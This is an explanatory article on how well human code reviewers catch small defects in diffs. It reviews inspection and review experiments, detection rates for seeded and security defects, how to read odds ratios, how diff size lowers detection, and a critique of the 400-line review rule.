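# How reliably human reviewers notice small changes in large code diffs

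## What happens when a person reviews a code diff?

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. Companies and open-source projects do this routinely, and many require at least one reviewer's approval before accepting a change. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds, removes or alters, usually grouped by file, and seldom reads the whole program. A diff can run from one line to several thousand, and a fault in it can be as small as a single character.

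### A small example

Suppose an online shop wants its order emails to show a delivery date. A programmer writes the change, describes it as "Add delivery date to order email", and the diff looks like this (the shop and its code are invented):

```diff
--- a/orders/email.py
+++ b/orders/email.py
@@ -14,6 +14,7 @@ def order_email(order):
         f"Total: {order.total}",
         f"Ship to: {order.address}",
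         f"Paid by: {order.payment_method}",
+        f"Arrives: {order.delivery_date}",
     ]
     body = "\n".join(lines)
     return body
--- a/orders/refund.py
+++ b/orders/refund.py
@@ -31,7 +31,7 @@ def can_refund(order, today):
     if order.status == "cancelled":
         return False
     age = (today - order.paid_on).days
-    if age <= 30:
+    if age < 30:
         return True
     log_refusal(order)
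     return False
```

A plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign marks a removed one, so a changed line appears as a removal followed by an addition. The unmarked lines are context, unchanged code that shows where the edit is. The version-control program Git shows three lines of context on each side by default, according to its manual page *diff-context-options* (2025). The rest of both files is hidden unless the reviewer asks for it.

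The edit to the email file matches the description. In the refund file, `<=` has become `<`, so a customer who asks for a refund exactly thirty days after paying no longer gets one. If the shop promises refunds for thirty days, this change is a defect, a fault that makes the code behave wrongly. It is also an unannounced edit, because the description does not mention it.

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, the author would submit this as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes for others to review before someone merges it into the main version. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment without taking a position, request changes, or approve the changes as ready to merge. Reviewers can also comment on particular lines, and the administrators of a repository (the stored code with its history) can require approval before merging.

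At Google, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), the author first checks the diff alone, along with the results of automatic analyses, and then sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments, the author replies or uploads a new version, and the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me") once satisfied. Across about 9 million logged changes, the median size was 24 lines, the median number of reviewers was one, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of resolving comments.

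### From the inspection meeting to the browser

Code review began as a far more laborious process. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure in use at IBM that needed about four people: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. The group started with an overview if it needed one. Each member then studied the material alone, at roughly 125 lines of code an hour, and the group met to inspect it at roughly 150. In the meeting, a reader talked the others through the material, covering every piece of logic at least once. The group recorded errors but did not try to solve them. The coder fixed them afterwards, and the moderator checked that every fix had been made. Fagan advised stopping after two hours, because teams found fewer errors beyond that point, and gave inspectors checklists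 of what to look for. One checklist question was whether a branch tests the correct condition, which would have led inspectors directly to the refund edit.

All this took about 90 to 100 person-hours per inspection in systems programming, and everyone had to be free at the same time. Until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects instead reviewed changes by email, with authors posting them to mailing lists for others to criticise. Tools then put the diff, the discussion and the decision on one screen. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a study of Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird gave this practice its usual name, modern code review, and described it as informal, tool-based and regular. It has since regained some formality. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) note that many teams now have checklists, a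 required number of approvals and a target for how quickly reviewers respond.

The move from Fagan's inspections to review in a browser changed both what reviewers see and how their reading is supervised. Baum and Schneider, in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, call today's practice change-based because the scope of a review is the edits made in one unit of work rather than a whole module. In Fagan's inspections, a reader took the group through all the logic, so every participant at least heard it. A reviewer at a browser decides alone which files to read and how closely, and nobody else is present to notice a skipped file.

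Teams also use review for more than finding defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers, of whom 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing and 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. Respondents also valued finding better solutions, sharing knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes. An early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make people write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

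Reviewers who focus on one of these aims can neglect another. One senior developer at Microsoft had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, 29% were about code improvement and 14% were about defects, mostly minor logic errors. The 14% figure is weak evidence of how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained.

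### Six steps from a faulty edit to its correction

Studies that observe reviewers at work have found a fairly consistent pattern. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had ten developers think aloud through 34 reviews. The developers first worked out what the change was for, then repeated a cycle of understanding a piece of code, judging it and deciding what to do next. Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, observed ten experienced reviewers over 25 reviews and also found that they tended to gather context before inspecting the code. Individual approaches still vary. Some of the Microsoft reviewers read the description thoroughly, while others went directly to a file they knew.

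For a single faulty edit, the path to a correction runs through six steps:

1. The reviewer opens the file, or scrolls to it.
2. The reviewer looks at the changed line.
3. The reviewer understands what the line does. Here, that `<` shuts out the thirtieth day.
4. The reviewer recognises that this is wrong, which takes knowing what the shop promises its customers.
5. The reviewer reports it.
6. The author acts on the report and corrects the code.

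A failure at any step is enough to leave the defect in place, but the remedy depends on the step. A reviewer who never opened `refund.py` needs a different remedy from one who read the line but did not know the refund policy. It therefore matters which steps a piece of evidence covers, and most kinds cover only one or two.

Screen records cover the opening of the file. Google's review tool logs when a person opens a change, views a diff, comments and approves, and Sadowski and colleagues estimated reviewing time by joining actions no more than ten minutes apart. Such a log puts a diff on someone's screen for a certain time. It cannot place the person's eyes on line 34, or even establish that the person was still in the room. The "viewed" mark described in GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* is weaker still as evidence of reading, because the reviewer sets it by hand. (It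 does lapse if the file changes afterwards, which at least prevents an old mark from covering new code.)

Eye tracking provides evidence about the second step by using a camera to record which lines a reviewer looks at and for how long. A long look may mean careful checking or confusion, so researchers have to assess understanding in other ways, such as asking questions after the review or having reviewers think aloud. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues say that nobody can observe a reviewer's cognitive processes directly, so they inferred them from the questions that reviewers asked.

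Comments are evidence of the fifth step, and a comment that describes the fault correctly is good evidence that the reviewer completed the first four. The absence of a comment is much harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have stopped at any of the earlier steps, or may have seen the fault and decided it was not worth an argument. Automated services now also comment in the same discussions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, warn that machine comments can inflate the apparent effort of review unless researchers separate them from human ones.

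Later bug fixes can show that a defect escaped review, but not at which step the review failed. For example, a programmer might repair the refund rule three months later and trace the fault to this pull request. Data from bug fixes also leave out defects that no one has yet run into.

### Planted defects and how to count them

Experimenters plant faults, called seeded defects, in a diff before people review it, so they can tell which ones the reviewers miss. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli took three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, and added faults until the small change held 3 defects and the two large ones held 9 and 10. The faults ranged from misspelled messages to a possible stall in code that runs several tasks at once. Fifty people, nearly all professionals, completed all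 three reviews in a browser that showed old and new code side by side.

Someone then has to decide which remarks count as finding a defect. Baum and colleagues read every remark and accepted those that were in the right place and could have made the author aware of the defect. A complaint about style on the faulty line did not count. So even when a defect is seeded, researchers normally learn whether a reviewer found it from the fifth step, the report. Seeding gives them a known total to compare the reports with.

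Detection rate and review effectiveness are easy to confuse. A defect's detection rate is the share of reviewers who report it, while a reviewer's effectiveness is the share of all the defects in the diff that the reviewer reports. If ten people review a diff with four defects and all report only the same three, average effectiveness is 75%, but the detection rate for the fourth defect is zero. The detection rate is therefore the relevant measure when the concern is one small edit in a large diff.

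Fagan used an early version of effectiveness called "error detection efficiency", the percentage of errors in a product before an inspection that the inspection found. Outside an experiment, the total number of errors is never certain because it has to include those that surface later in testing and use. Any that stay hidden make the inspection look more effective than it was. "Efficiency" has since changed meaning, and Baum and colleagues use it for defects found per hour.

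Defects also differ in how much code a reviewer must keep in mind to notice them. A delocalized defect is one that a person can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In the small jEdit change, one file defines an operation that takes a column's old position and then its new one, and another file calls it with the two positions swapped, though each piece of code looks fine by itself. The same diff contained off-by-one errors in boundary checks, which a reader could spot from those lines alone. The refund edit is a local defect if a comment beside it states the policy, and a delocalized one if the thirty-day promise appears only in another file.

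### Reading an odds ratio

Research on code review often compares two conditions using an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The probability of an event is the number of times it happened divided by the total number of cases, while its odds are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. For example, in a study by Baum and colleagues, 25 reviewers encountered one pair of swapped arguments in the small change and another in the first large change they reviewed.

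| | Found | Missed | Probability of finding | Odds of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 19 | 6 | 19/25 = 76% | 19/6 = 3.17 |
| Large change | 9 | 16 | 9/25 = 36% | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Small divided by large | | | 2.1 | 5.6 |

Reviewers were only about twice as likely to find the defect in the small change, although the odds ratio is 5.6. The odds ratio can't be read as a ratio of probabilities here, because 5.6 times 36% is more than 200%. The two ratios are close only when the event is rare in both groups. For probabilities of 2% and 1%, for example, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the ratio of probabilities is 2. An odds ratio reported without the underlying percentages therefore shows the direction of an effect but is a poor guide to its size.

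### Finding a defect and noticing an edit

Nearly all experiments on code review test whether people find defects. Baum and colleagues told participants to look only for correctness defects and encouraged them to leave a remark even when unsure. That is a sensible way to study defect detection, but it doesn't show whether reviewers notice a change that breaks nothing and that nobody told them about.

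Suppose the shop's managers had decided to shorten the refund period by a day. The edit from `<=` to `<` would then be correct, and an experiment of this kind would have nothing to score. A reviewer who saw the edit and accepted it would leave the same record as one who never saw it. The team might still care about the difference, because a change to refund terms has gone out under a description that mentions only emails. Such descriptions are common enough to matter. One developer interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird complained of authors who say they are doing one thing while doing many more.

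Detection rates only partly measure how often reviewers notice changes. A reviewer who correctly reports a faulty line has noticed it, but others may have noticed it without recognizing the fault, so the detection rate is a lower bound on the share of reviewers who noticed that line. This bound doesn't apply to harmless or merely unwanted edits, because a reviewer looking for faults has less reason to stop at them. Measuring how often reviewers notice those edits would require a different experiment that asks them afterwards what had changed.

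## What share of defects do reviewers find?

Published figures range from 3% to 82%, but they measure different things. The 82% is the share of defects found across a whole program in an inspection that Fagan described, in which small groups went through the program's design and then its code. The 3% is the detection rate for a single defect. Only one of 33 reviewers reported that a 160-line change wrote users' passwords into an error log.

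### High yields from the early inspections

The 82% figure comes from one application at the insurer Aetna. Two programmers wrote its 4,439 COBOL statements in 1975, and groups of three to five people inspected them. According to Fagan, the inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then revealed another 8 per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more. The inspectors had therefore found 82% of the total of 46 errors per thousand statements.

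This was a good result for Aetna, but we can infer little from it about a lone reviewer working in a browser. The 38 include errors that the inspectors caught in the design, before anyone had written the code. In a systems-programming project, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, so, as Fagan pointed out, each inspection alone found less. Fagan also warned that the results depended on many factors and could not represent every situation. The inspectors had also studied the kinds of error that recent inspections had found most often, which is preparation that few reviewers get today. They did this because, in Fagan's experience, people find errors well only after being taught or prompted.

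Boehm and Basili give another high figure, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) cite it in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* and explain why such percentages are hard to compare. Some researchers count a defect only if it makes the program fail. Others count any incorrect code, and the broadest definition includes every departure from quality, such as a badly chosen variable name. A team that uses the broadest definition can report finding a high share of defects and still have missed the refund edit.

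### One reader and nine known faults

The share is much lower when people work alone and the experimenters know how many defects there are. *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) compares three experiments with 30, 14 and 22 participants, all students or student interns. Each participant inspected one small program and tested another, with about two hours for each task. Each program had 190 to 254 lines and nine known faults. The programs included a line counter, a routine for collecting spacecraft data and smart-card software.

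The researchers counted only the reported problems that matched one of the nine faults on their list. On average, inspection found 2.43, 2.93 and 2.46 faults in the three experiments, or 27%, 33% and 27% of the total. The faults in the first two experiments were mistakes a programmer had made while writing the code, whereas the experimenters planted those in the third. The similar results are weak evidence that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones, because the participants, programs and instructions also differed.

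Individuals varied a great deal around these averages. In the first experiment the standard deviation was 1.5 faults, so finding one fault and finding four were both ordinary results. Inexperience can't fully explain this variation. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* describes 59 highly experienced professionals who also differed enormously when they looked for errors in a small program.

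The students did not do clearly better by testing programs than by reading the code. When they tested, they detected averages of 3.27, 3.00 and 0.82 of the nine faults. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, compared 12 studies of inspection and testing and called the results somewhat inconclusive, but still recommended testing for code.

### Security faults in a change of about 140 lines

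Experiments on security give detection rates for particular faults, which is closer to the question of one bad edit. They concern vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds:

- SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a command to the database;
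- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser;
- cross-site request forgery, in which a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user never intended.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites this work as evidence that manual review is relatively ineffective against them.

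Their own experiment was closer to modern review. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant saw a Java change for managing employees' vacations in a browser tool that displayed the old and new code side by side. The invitation described research on improving code review and did not mention security. Participants worked at their own pace while the software recorded the time.

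Every participant's change contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual situation, and one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. In the 137-line version, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command, a textbook SQL injection. In the 145-line version, it accepted an amount without checking the range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Reviewers could recognise either vulnerability from the changed code alone. Two of the researchers judged whether a remark identified the vulnerability and checked their judgement against what the participant said afterwards.

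Of the 80 people whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it. Only 14 of the 66 whose code contained the unchecked amount reported that defect (21%; the paper's prose gives 18%, which doesn't match its own counts). The ordinary bug was reported by 76 of 146 (52%). The researchers describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.9). The share of reviewers who found it was about three times as high as for the unchecked amount.

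Checking the input would have fixed both vulnerabilities, so the gap in detection probably has little to do with how hard the flaws are to understand. Programmers know SQL injection from textbooks and even jokes, and the most common explanation from those who found it was that it is common and easy to notice. The unchecked amount has no such familiar example, and a reviewer has to imagine someone typing a negative number.

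Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked amount did. The other 60 people never found the vulnerability in their code. Lack of knowledge cannot explain why the 20 who succeeded the second time failed the first time. Most said they had been looking for something else. A few had seen the SQL injection the first time but had not reported it because they were not sure it was a problem, which is direct evidence that reviewers sometimes notice faults without reporting them.

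On the second look, nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it. Eight people who had found it earlier or mistaken it for the vulnerability said that confusion was why they missed the unchecked amount.

### What happened when reviewers were told to look

If reviewers do better after being warned that they missed something, the improvement could come from the warning or from the second try. To separate these effects, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave different instructions to different people from the start. Their 150 participants reviewed a 160-line Java change for registering users of a web service, which had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

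Thirty-three participants received no special instruction. Another 41 learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining 76 received the same instruction and a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items tailored to this change. As before, the researchers judged the participants' remarks and compared them with the participants' own accounts. For the checklist groups, they also considered the checklist answers.

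The table sets the results beside those of the 2021 experiment, leaving out the checklist groups and the second look.

| Defect | Told to look for security? | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Ordinary corner-case bug (2021) | No | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Unchecked amount (2021) | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
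| MD5 for passwords (2022) | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Password in error log (2022) | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Password in error log (2022) | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The one-sentence instruction had the largest effect in the experiment. Adding either checklist made no significant difference. The password in the log was found by 46% of reviewers with each checklist and by 46% with the instruction alone. *Less is More* reports in its abstract that the instruction raised the probability of detection eightfold, but this figure too is an odds ratio. Across both vulnerabilities, reviewers without the instruction made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%) and everyone else made 127 of 234 (54%), which is about four and a half times the share.

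The participants' explanations help show which misses the instruction can and cannot prevent. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log mostly said that they had concentrated on other things or overlooked the line. The one uninstructed reviewer who found it worked at a bank that warned its staff about exactly this mistake. Reviewers who missed the MD5 problem most often cited a lack of knowledge, and telling people to think about security does not teach them which hashing methods are broken. Some had also assumed that a separate security check would follow. More than half of the reviewers who knew what the researchers wanted still missed the password.

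Most reviewers at work get no such instruction. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers which issues they focus on during review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Some of them surely do, but the 12% found without an instruction is the better guide to ordinary reviews, because there the reviewer is checking whether the feature works and no one has mentioned passwords.

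### What reviewers report instead

Reviewers who miss a functional defect often make many other comments on the same code. Mäntylä and Lassenius analysed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. At the company, one to four reviewers read the code before a meeting, where a researcher took notes and recorded the discussion. The programmers who wrote the code had already tried it out, as programmers normally do before asking for a review.

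The reviews produced 388 findings at the company and 371 among the students. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behaviour. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects, meaning that they make code harder to understand or change, or more likely to acquire errors later. Examples include unclear names, missing comments, duplicated code and misplaced functions. Functional defects, which may make the program fail, made up about 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students'. Siy and Votta found a similar balance in an earlier analysis of 130 inspections, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, with 60% evolvability defects, 18% functional defects and 22% false alarms.

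These comments are useful. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius describe, programmers took 28% longer to add a feature to a poorly structured system than to a well-structured one that did the same thing. But like Bacchelli and Bird's comment counts, the proportions don't measure how many functional defects the reviewers missed. Suppose a change has two functional defects. One reviewer reports both, along with six bad names, and another reports one defect and three bad names. A quarter of each reviewer's comments concern functional defects, although the first reviewer found all of those defects and the second found half.

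A small share of review comments can cover a large share of the defects. Some people overlook this when they take a widely quoted Microsoft figure, that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, to mean that review does not find bugs. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* compares this to smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancers even though about 15% of smokers get the disease. The 75% figure does show that a long and busy review thread is poor evidence that anyone checked the behaviour of the code.

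### Experience and false alarms

The security experiments offer little evidence that a team could fix the problem by giving reviews to its most senior people. Among the 30 hired developers, those with more experience did not reliably produce more accurate or effective reviews. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, years of professional programming had no significant relation to finding the vulnerabilities once the statistical models took other factors into account.

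Some narrower kinds of experience did matter. In the 2021 study, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerabilities, as were those who said they actively considered security when writing code. The 2022 experiment confirmed the link with security-minded coding only for the password in the log, and did not confirm the link with frequent reviewing. Two security engineers who examined the 2022 change before the experiment found both of its vulnerabilities. Although they were only two people and had a security task, their result fits the banker's story. Knowing this particular kind of mistake seems to help more than years of writing software.

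False alarms make it harder to rank reviewers. Participants in the experiments that Runeson and colleagues compared had nothing to lose by reporting a suspicion, and they raised roughly as many false alarms as true ones, often as vague guesses. Among the 30 hired developers, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may therefore score better partly because they are more willing to report suspicions. At work, a false alarm takes up a colleague's time and may embarrass the reviewer, so reviewers may keep quiet about doubts that would count in their favor in an experiment.

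### Which way the laboratory errs

Experimenters partly choose how hard a planted defect is to find. A defect that everybody or nobody finds can't show whether an instruction helps. For the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues held 13 trial runs, partly to see how often people found the vulnerabilities. They later cited overall detection rates of 37% and 53% as a sign that neither vulnerability was too easy or too hard to find. This is sound design for comparing groups, but the defects aren't a random sample of the mistakes programmers make, so the rates could overstate or understate the share that reviewers find in practice.

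Several other features push the laboratory rate above what daily work would give. The best documented is the instruction to look for faults, given the rise from 12% to 54%. The high number of faults probably also raises it. The students had nine to find in about 200 lines, and each one they found gave them a reason to keep looking. Many real changes contain no functional defect, so a reviewer who has seen several clean ones in a row doesn't have that encouragement.

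The layout also helped. Both experiments by Braz and colleagues put the whole change on one page, and participants had to scroll past all of it to continue, so they couldn't leave a file unopened as reviewers of long diffs easily can. The changes were also short and had a single purpose, and Braz and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger or mixed ones. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers did find swapped arguments less often in a large change than in a small one.

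Some participants are also missing from the data. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers removed another 15, including people who had left no remarks and ignored the follow-up questions. The 2021 experiment counted only participants who entered at least one remark. These rules are reasonable for an experiment, but they exclude reviewers who glance at a change and approve it, even though at work their approval counts as much as anyone else's.

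Unfamiliar code, by contrast, lowers the laboratory rate. Braz and colleagues wrote their changes from scratch so that no participant would know the project, whereas a regular reviewer may know the surrounding code and what its users expect. This mattered little for their vulnerabilities, which anyone with the right general knowledge could recognise from the code alone. It would matter much more for the refund edit, because a reviewer new to the project has no way to know that the shop promises thirty days. Low stakes probably lower the laboratory rate too. Missing a fault had no consequences for the participants, and people may well read more carefully when they will have to work with the code afterwards. Inexperience is a further reason to expect a low rate from student participants, though the weak results for years of experience make it hard to say how much lower.

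No one has measured all these influences together, so a laboratory rate can't be reliably converted into a rate for a given team. The measured defect most similar to the refund edit is the corner-case bug in the vacation software, an ordinary logic error that the experimenters did not tell reviewers about. About half of the reviewers reported it, in roughly 140 lines that they had to scroll through to the end. For the same error in a long diff, with a description that draws attention elsewhere, half seems optimistic unless the reviewer knows the rule that the edit breaks.

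## How much does a larger diff lower the chance of finding one small defect?

In the clearest experiment on this question, the chance of finding a small defect fell by about half in the larger diff. Baum and colleagues planted the same kind of mistake in a change where reviewers saw 31 lines and in one where they saw 490. Of 50 people, 38 (76%) reported the mistake in the small change. In the large one, 32% to 40% did, depending on which of two such mistakes is counted and when the reviewer reached it.

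Many teams follow a rule of thumb that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The rule comes from a study in which analysts could count the defects that reviewers found but not the ones they missed.

### The same mistake in 31 lines and in 490

The mistake was a pair of swapped arguments, which are the values that one piece of code hands to another. In simplified form, these are the two lines from the small change, which let users of the text editor rearrange the columns in a list of files:

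```java
// In one file: the operation
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

// In another file: the call
columnMoved(event.getToIndex(), event.getFromIndex());
```

When a user drags column 2 to position 5, this call moves column 5 to position 2. The Java code compiles because both arguments are integers, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the two lines.

The 490-line change switched the editor's file operations to a new way of running tasks in the background and contained two other swaps of this kind. Half of the participants reviewed it straight after the small change, while the other half reviewed a 233-line change in between.

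| Swap in the 490-line change | When reviewers saw that change | Found the swap in the small change | Found this swap in the large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 | Before the 233-line change | 19 of 25 (76%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Swap 2 | Before the 233-line change | 19 of 25 (76%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Swap 1 | After the 233-line change | 19 of 25 (76%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Swap 2 | After the 233-line change | 19 of 25 (76%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

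All four differences are too large to put down to chance, but the percentages are rough because each group had only 25 people. A result of 9 out of 25, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 57%.

The same people reviewed both changes. Of the 38 who reported the swap in the small change, only 18 reported Swap 1 and only 15 reported Swap 2. More than half therefore missed the mistake when they met it again in the same session. They had just recognised it in the small change, so unfamiliarity with swapped arguments can't explain why they missed it.

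Across all the planted defects, reviewers found 59% in the small change and 35% in the large ones. This comparison is less fair than the one for swaps because the changes contained different defects, and Baum and colleagues warn that the figures depend heavily on which defects they planted. A rough split of their published averages suggests that reviewers found half of the local defects in the small change, against 41% in the 233-line change and 35% in the 490-line one. This drop is smaller than the one for swaps, which might mean that size does less harm when the evidence of a defect is all in one place. But the small change had only two local defects, so this is a hint at most.

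### What else differed between the reviews

Everyone did the small review before the large ones, so some of the fall in detection could come from tiredness or boredom rather than size. People found the swaps about as often when the 490-line change came last as when it came second, which is some evidence against this. But tiredness or boredom could still have lowered detection after the first review.

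The small change also had unusually many faults, with one for every ten lines shown, compared with one for every 54 lines in the largest change. One participant said they rarely saw code that bad. Finding so many faults probably encouraged people to keep looking, so the detection rate for a single swap in an otherwise clean 31-line diff would be lower than 76%.

Another complication is that the experiment also tested whether the order of the code affects reviewers. The researchers showed each large change in one of four orders, two of them designed to be as unhelpful as possible. By their counts of participants, 64 of the 100 large reviews used one of the unhelpful orders. They found no statistically significant effect of order, but their sample was smaller than planned, so the unhelpful orders could still account for part of the fall in detection.

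Two other features of the study probably made the fall look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Much of the 490-line change was moved code, which reviewers can often skim, so it contained less new material than its length suggests. Also, only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review finished all three, and those who dropped out had on average done worse on the small change. Baum and colleagues expected stronger effects in a more representative sample of developers.

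These influences have opposing effects, and the experiment compared only one type of mistake in two pieces of code. A drop by half is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for defects that require comparing two places, but the size of the drop may vary.

### Overload or haste?

Reviewers were shown about 16 times as many lines for the largest change as for the smallest, but they spent less than three times as long on it. Dividing the lines shown by the average time gives a rough reading speed for each change.

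| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59% |
| Large, with much moved code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 35% |
| Large, with more complex logic | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35% |

Haste seems to explain this, and some of the other results fit. When Baum and colleagues modeled the total number of defects a person found, review time was the only predictor strong enough to keep. About 15 extra minutes across the three reviews was associated with one more defect found. This does not prove that more time would have helped, because conscientious people may both read longer and find more, and writing a remark about each defect also takes time.

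Haste explains the results for the two large changes less well. Reviewers read the 490-line change at more than twice the speed of the 233-line one and found the same share of its defects. The moved code can explain the speed. The shorter change also had more logic to check, scoring 83 to the longer one's 57 on a standard count of the separate paths through code. Line count is therefore a poor guide to how much work a diff contains, and fast reading is not always careless.

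Participants also spent about 21 minutes on their last review, compared with 30 on the one before. They found fewer defects overall, an average of 2.98 instead of 3.68, but were no worse at finding the swaps. If lack of time were the main reason for missing swaps, they should have missed more of them in the shorter review.

The alternative is that a large change overloads reviewers, giving them more to keep in mind than they can manage, however hard they try. If so, the chance of finding a defect should have fallen more for people with less working memory as the change grew. Baum and colleagues found no reliable difference, though 45 people is a small sample for such a test. They could not tell whether reviewers were overloaded or had put in less effort than the task needed. This matters because an extra half hour would help a hurried reviewer but might do little for an overloaded one.

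Even without an answer, these speeds show that careful reading soon takes too long to be practical. At the pace of the small review, a 2,000-line diff would take nine hours. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan gave for inspection meetings, it would take more than thirteen. Diffs may also be getting longer. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about one software team, reports that the average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817. At 220 lines an hour, the older average takes about an hour to read and the newer one nearly four. The post recommends staying below 200 lines, citing a study at the network company Cisco.

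### Where the 400-line rule comes from

During the ten-month study, which ended in May 2006, 50 developers of Cisco's conferencing software carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. They used a tool made by Smart Bear, which sold it to software teams and also analysed the study's results. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, stressed to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers were reviewing production code, not doing an academic exercise. This is a real advantage over experiments in which nothing is at stake.

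*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own account on AgileConnection, sets 200 lines as a good limit for one review and 400 as the absolute maximum. The evidence is a graph in which defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, drops sharply once a review exceeds 200 lines. The article recommends treating this density as a measure of review effectiveness.

Comparing the number of defects found works when two people review the same code. If one finds six defects and the other finds three, the first did better. It doesn't work when they review different code, because the number of defects found also depends on how many the code contained. The invented figures below show the problem.

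| | Small diff | Large diff with few defects | Large diff with many defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Defects found | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Found per thousand lines | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of defects found | 60% | 60% | 12% |

The density of defects found falls from 30 to 6 in both large diffs. In one, the reviewer did exactly as well as in the small diff, and in the other the reviewer missed nearly all the defects. Smart Bear knew how many lines there were and how many defects reviewers found, but not how many were present, so its graph cannot be used to tell these cases apart. A large diff could easily have fewer defects per line, for instance because most of it is moved code or repetitive test data.

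Small diffs also produce high defect densities because the defect count is divided by fewer lines. One defect in a 20-line diff is 50 per thousand lines, and one defect in a 400-line diff is 2.5. If every review found one defect regardless of size, density would still fall steeply as diffs grew.

The study's broad definition of "defect" adds to the difficulty. According to mikeconley.ca's summary, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the analysts counted any code change that would not have happened without the review, so a renamed variable would qualify. They did not fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so they read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

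In the blog post *A bogus study on code review* (2017), the programmer Wesley Aptekar-Cassels recovered 213 data points from the graph's file. Only two were above 400 lines, which is very little evidence for calling 400 the maximum. Another 147 had a defect density of zero, and 138 of those were reviews of 100 lines or fewer. If density measured effectiveness, these reviews would be total failures, mostly in the range that the rule recommends. The post concludes that the graph shows the opposite of what Smart Bear claimed, but this goes too far, because many of the short changes probably had nothing wrong with them. The post also notes that the figures mean something only if the true number of defects per line is the same at every size, and Aptekar-Cassels thinks that Smart Bear's advice is mostly right even though these data don't prove it.

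Other research shows that a count of findings can be misleading. Rigby and colleagues (2014), whose work Baum and colleagues discuss, found that reviewers of open-source projects reported more defects in larger changes. Baum and colleagues suggest that larger changes contain more defects but reviewers find a smaller share of them. The number of reported defects rises with the size of the change while their density falls, and neither figure measures the share of defects that reviewers detect.

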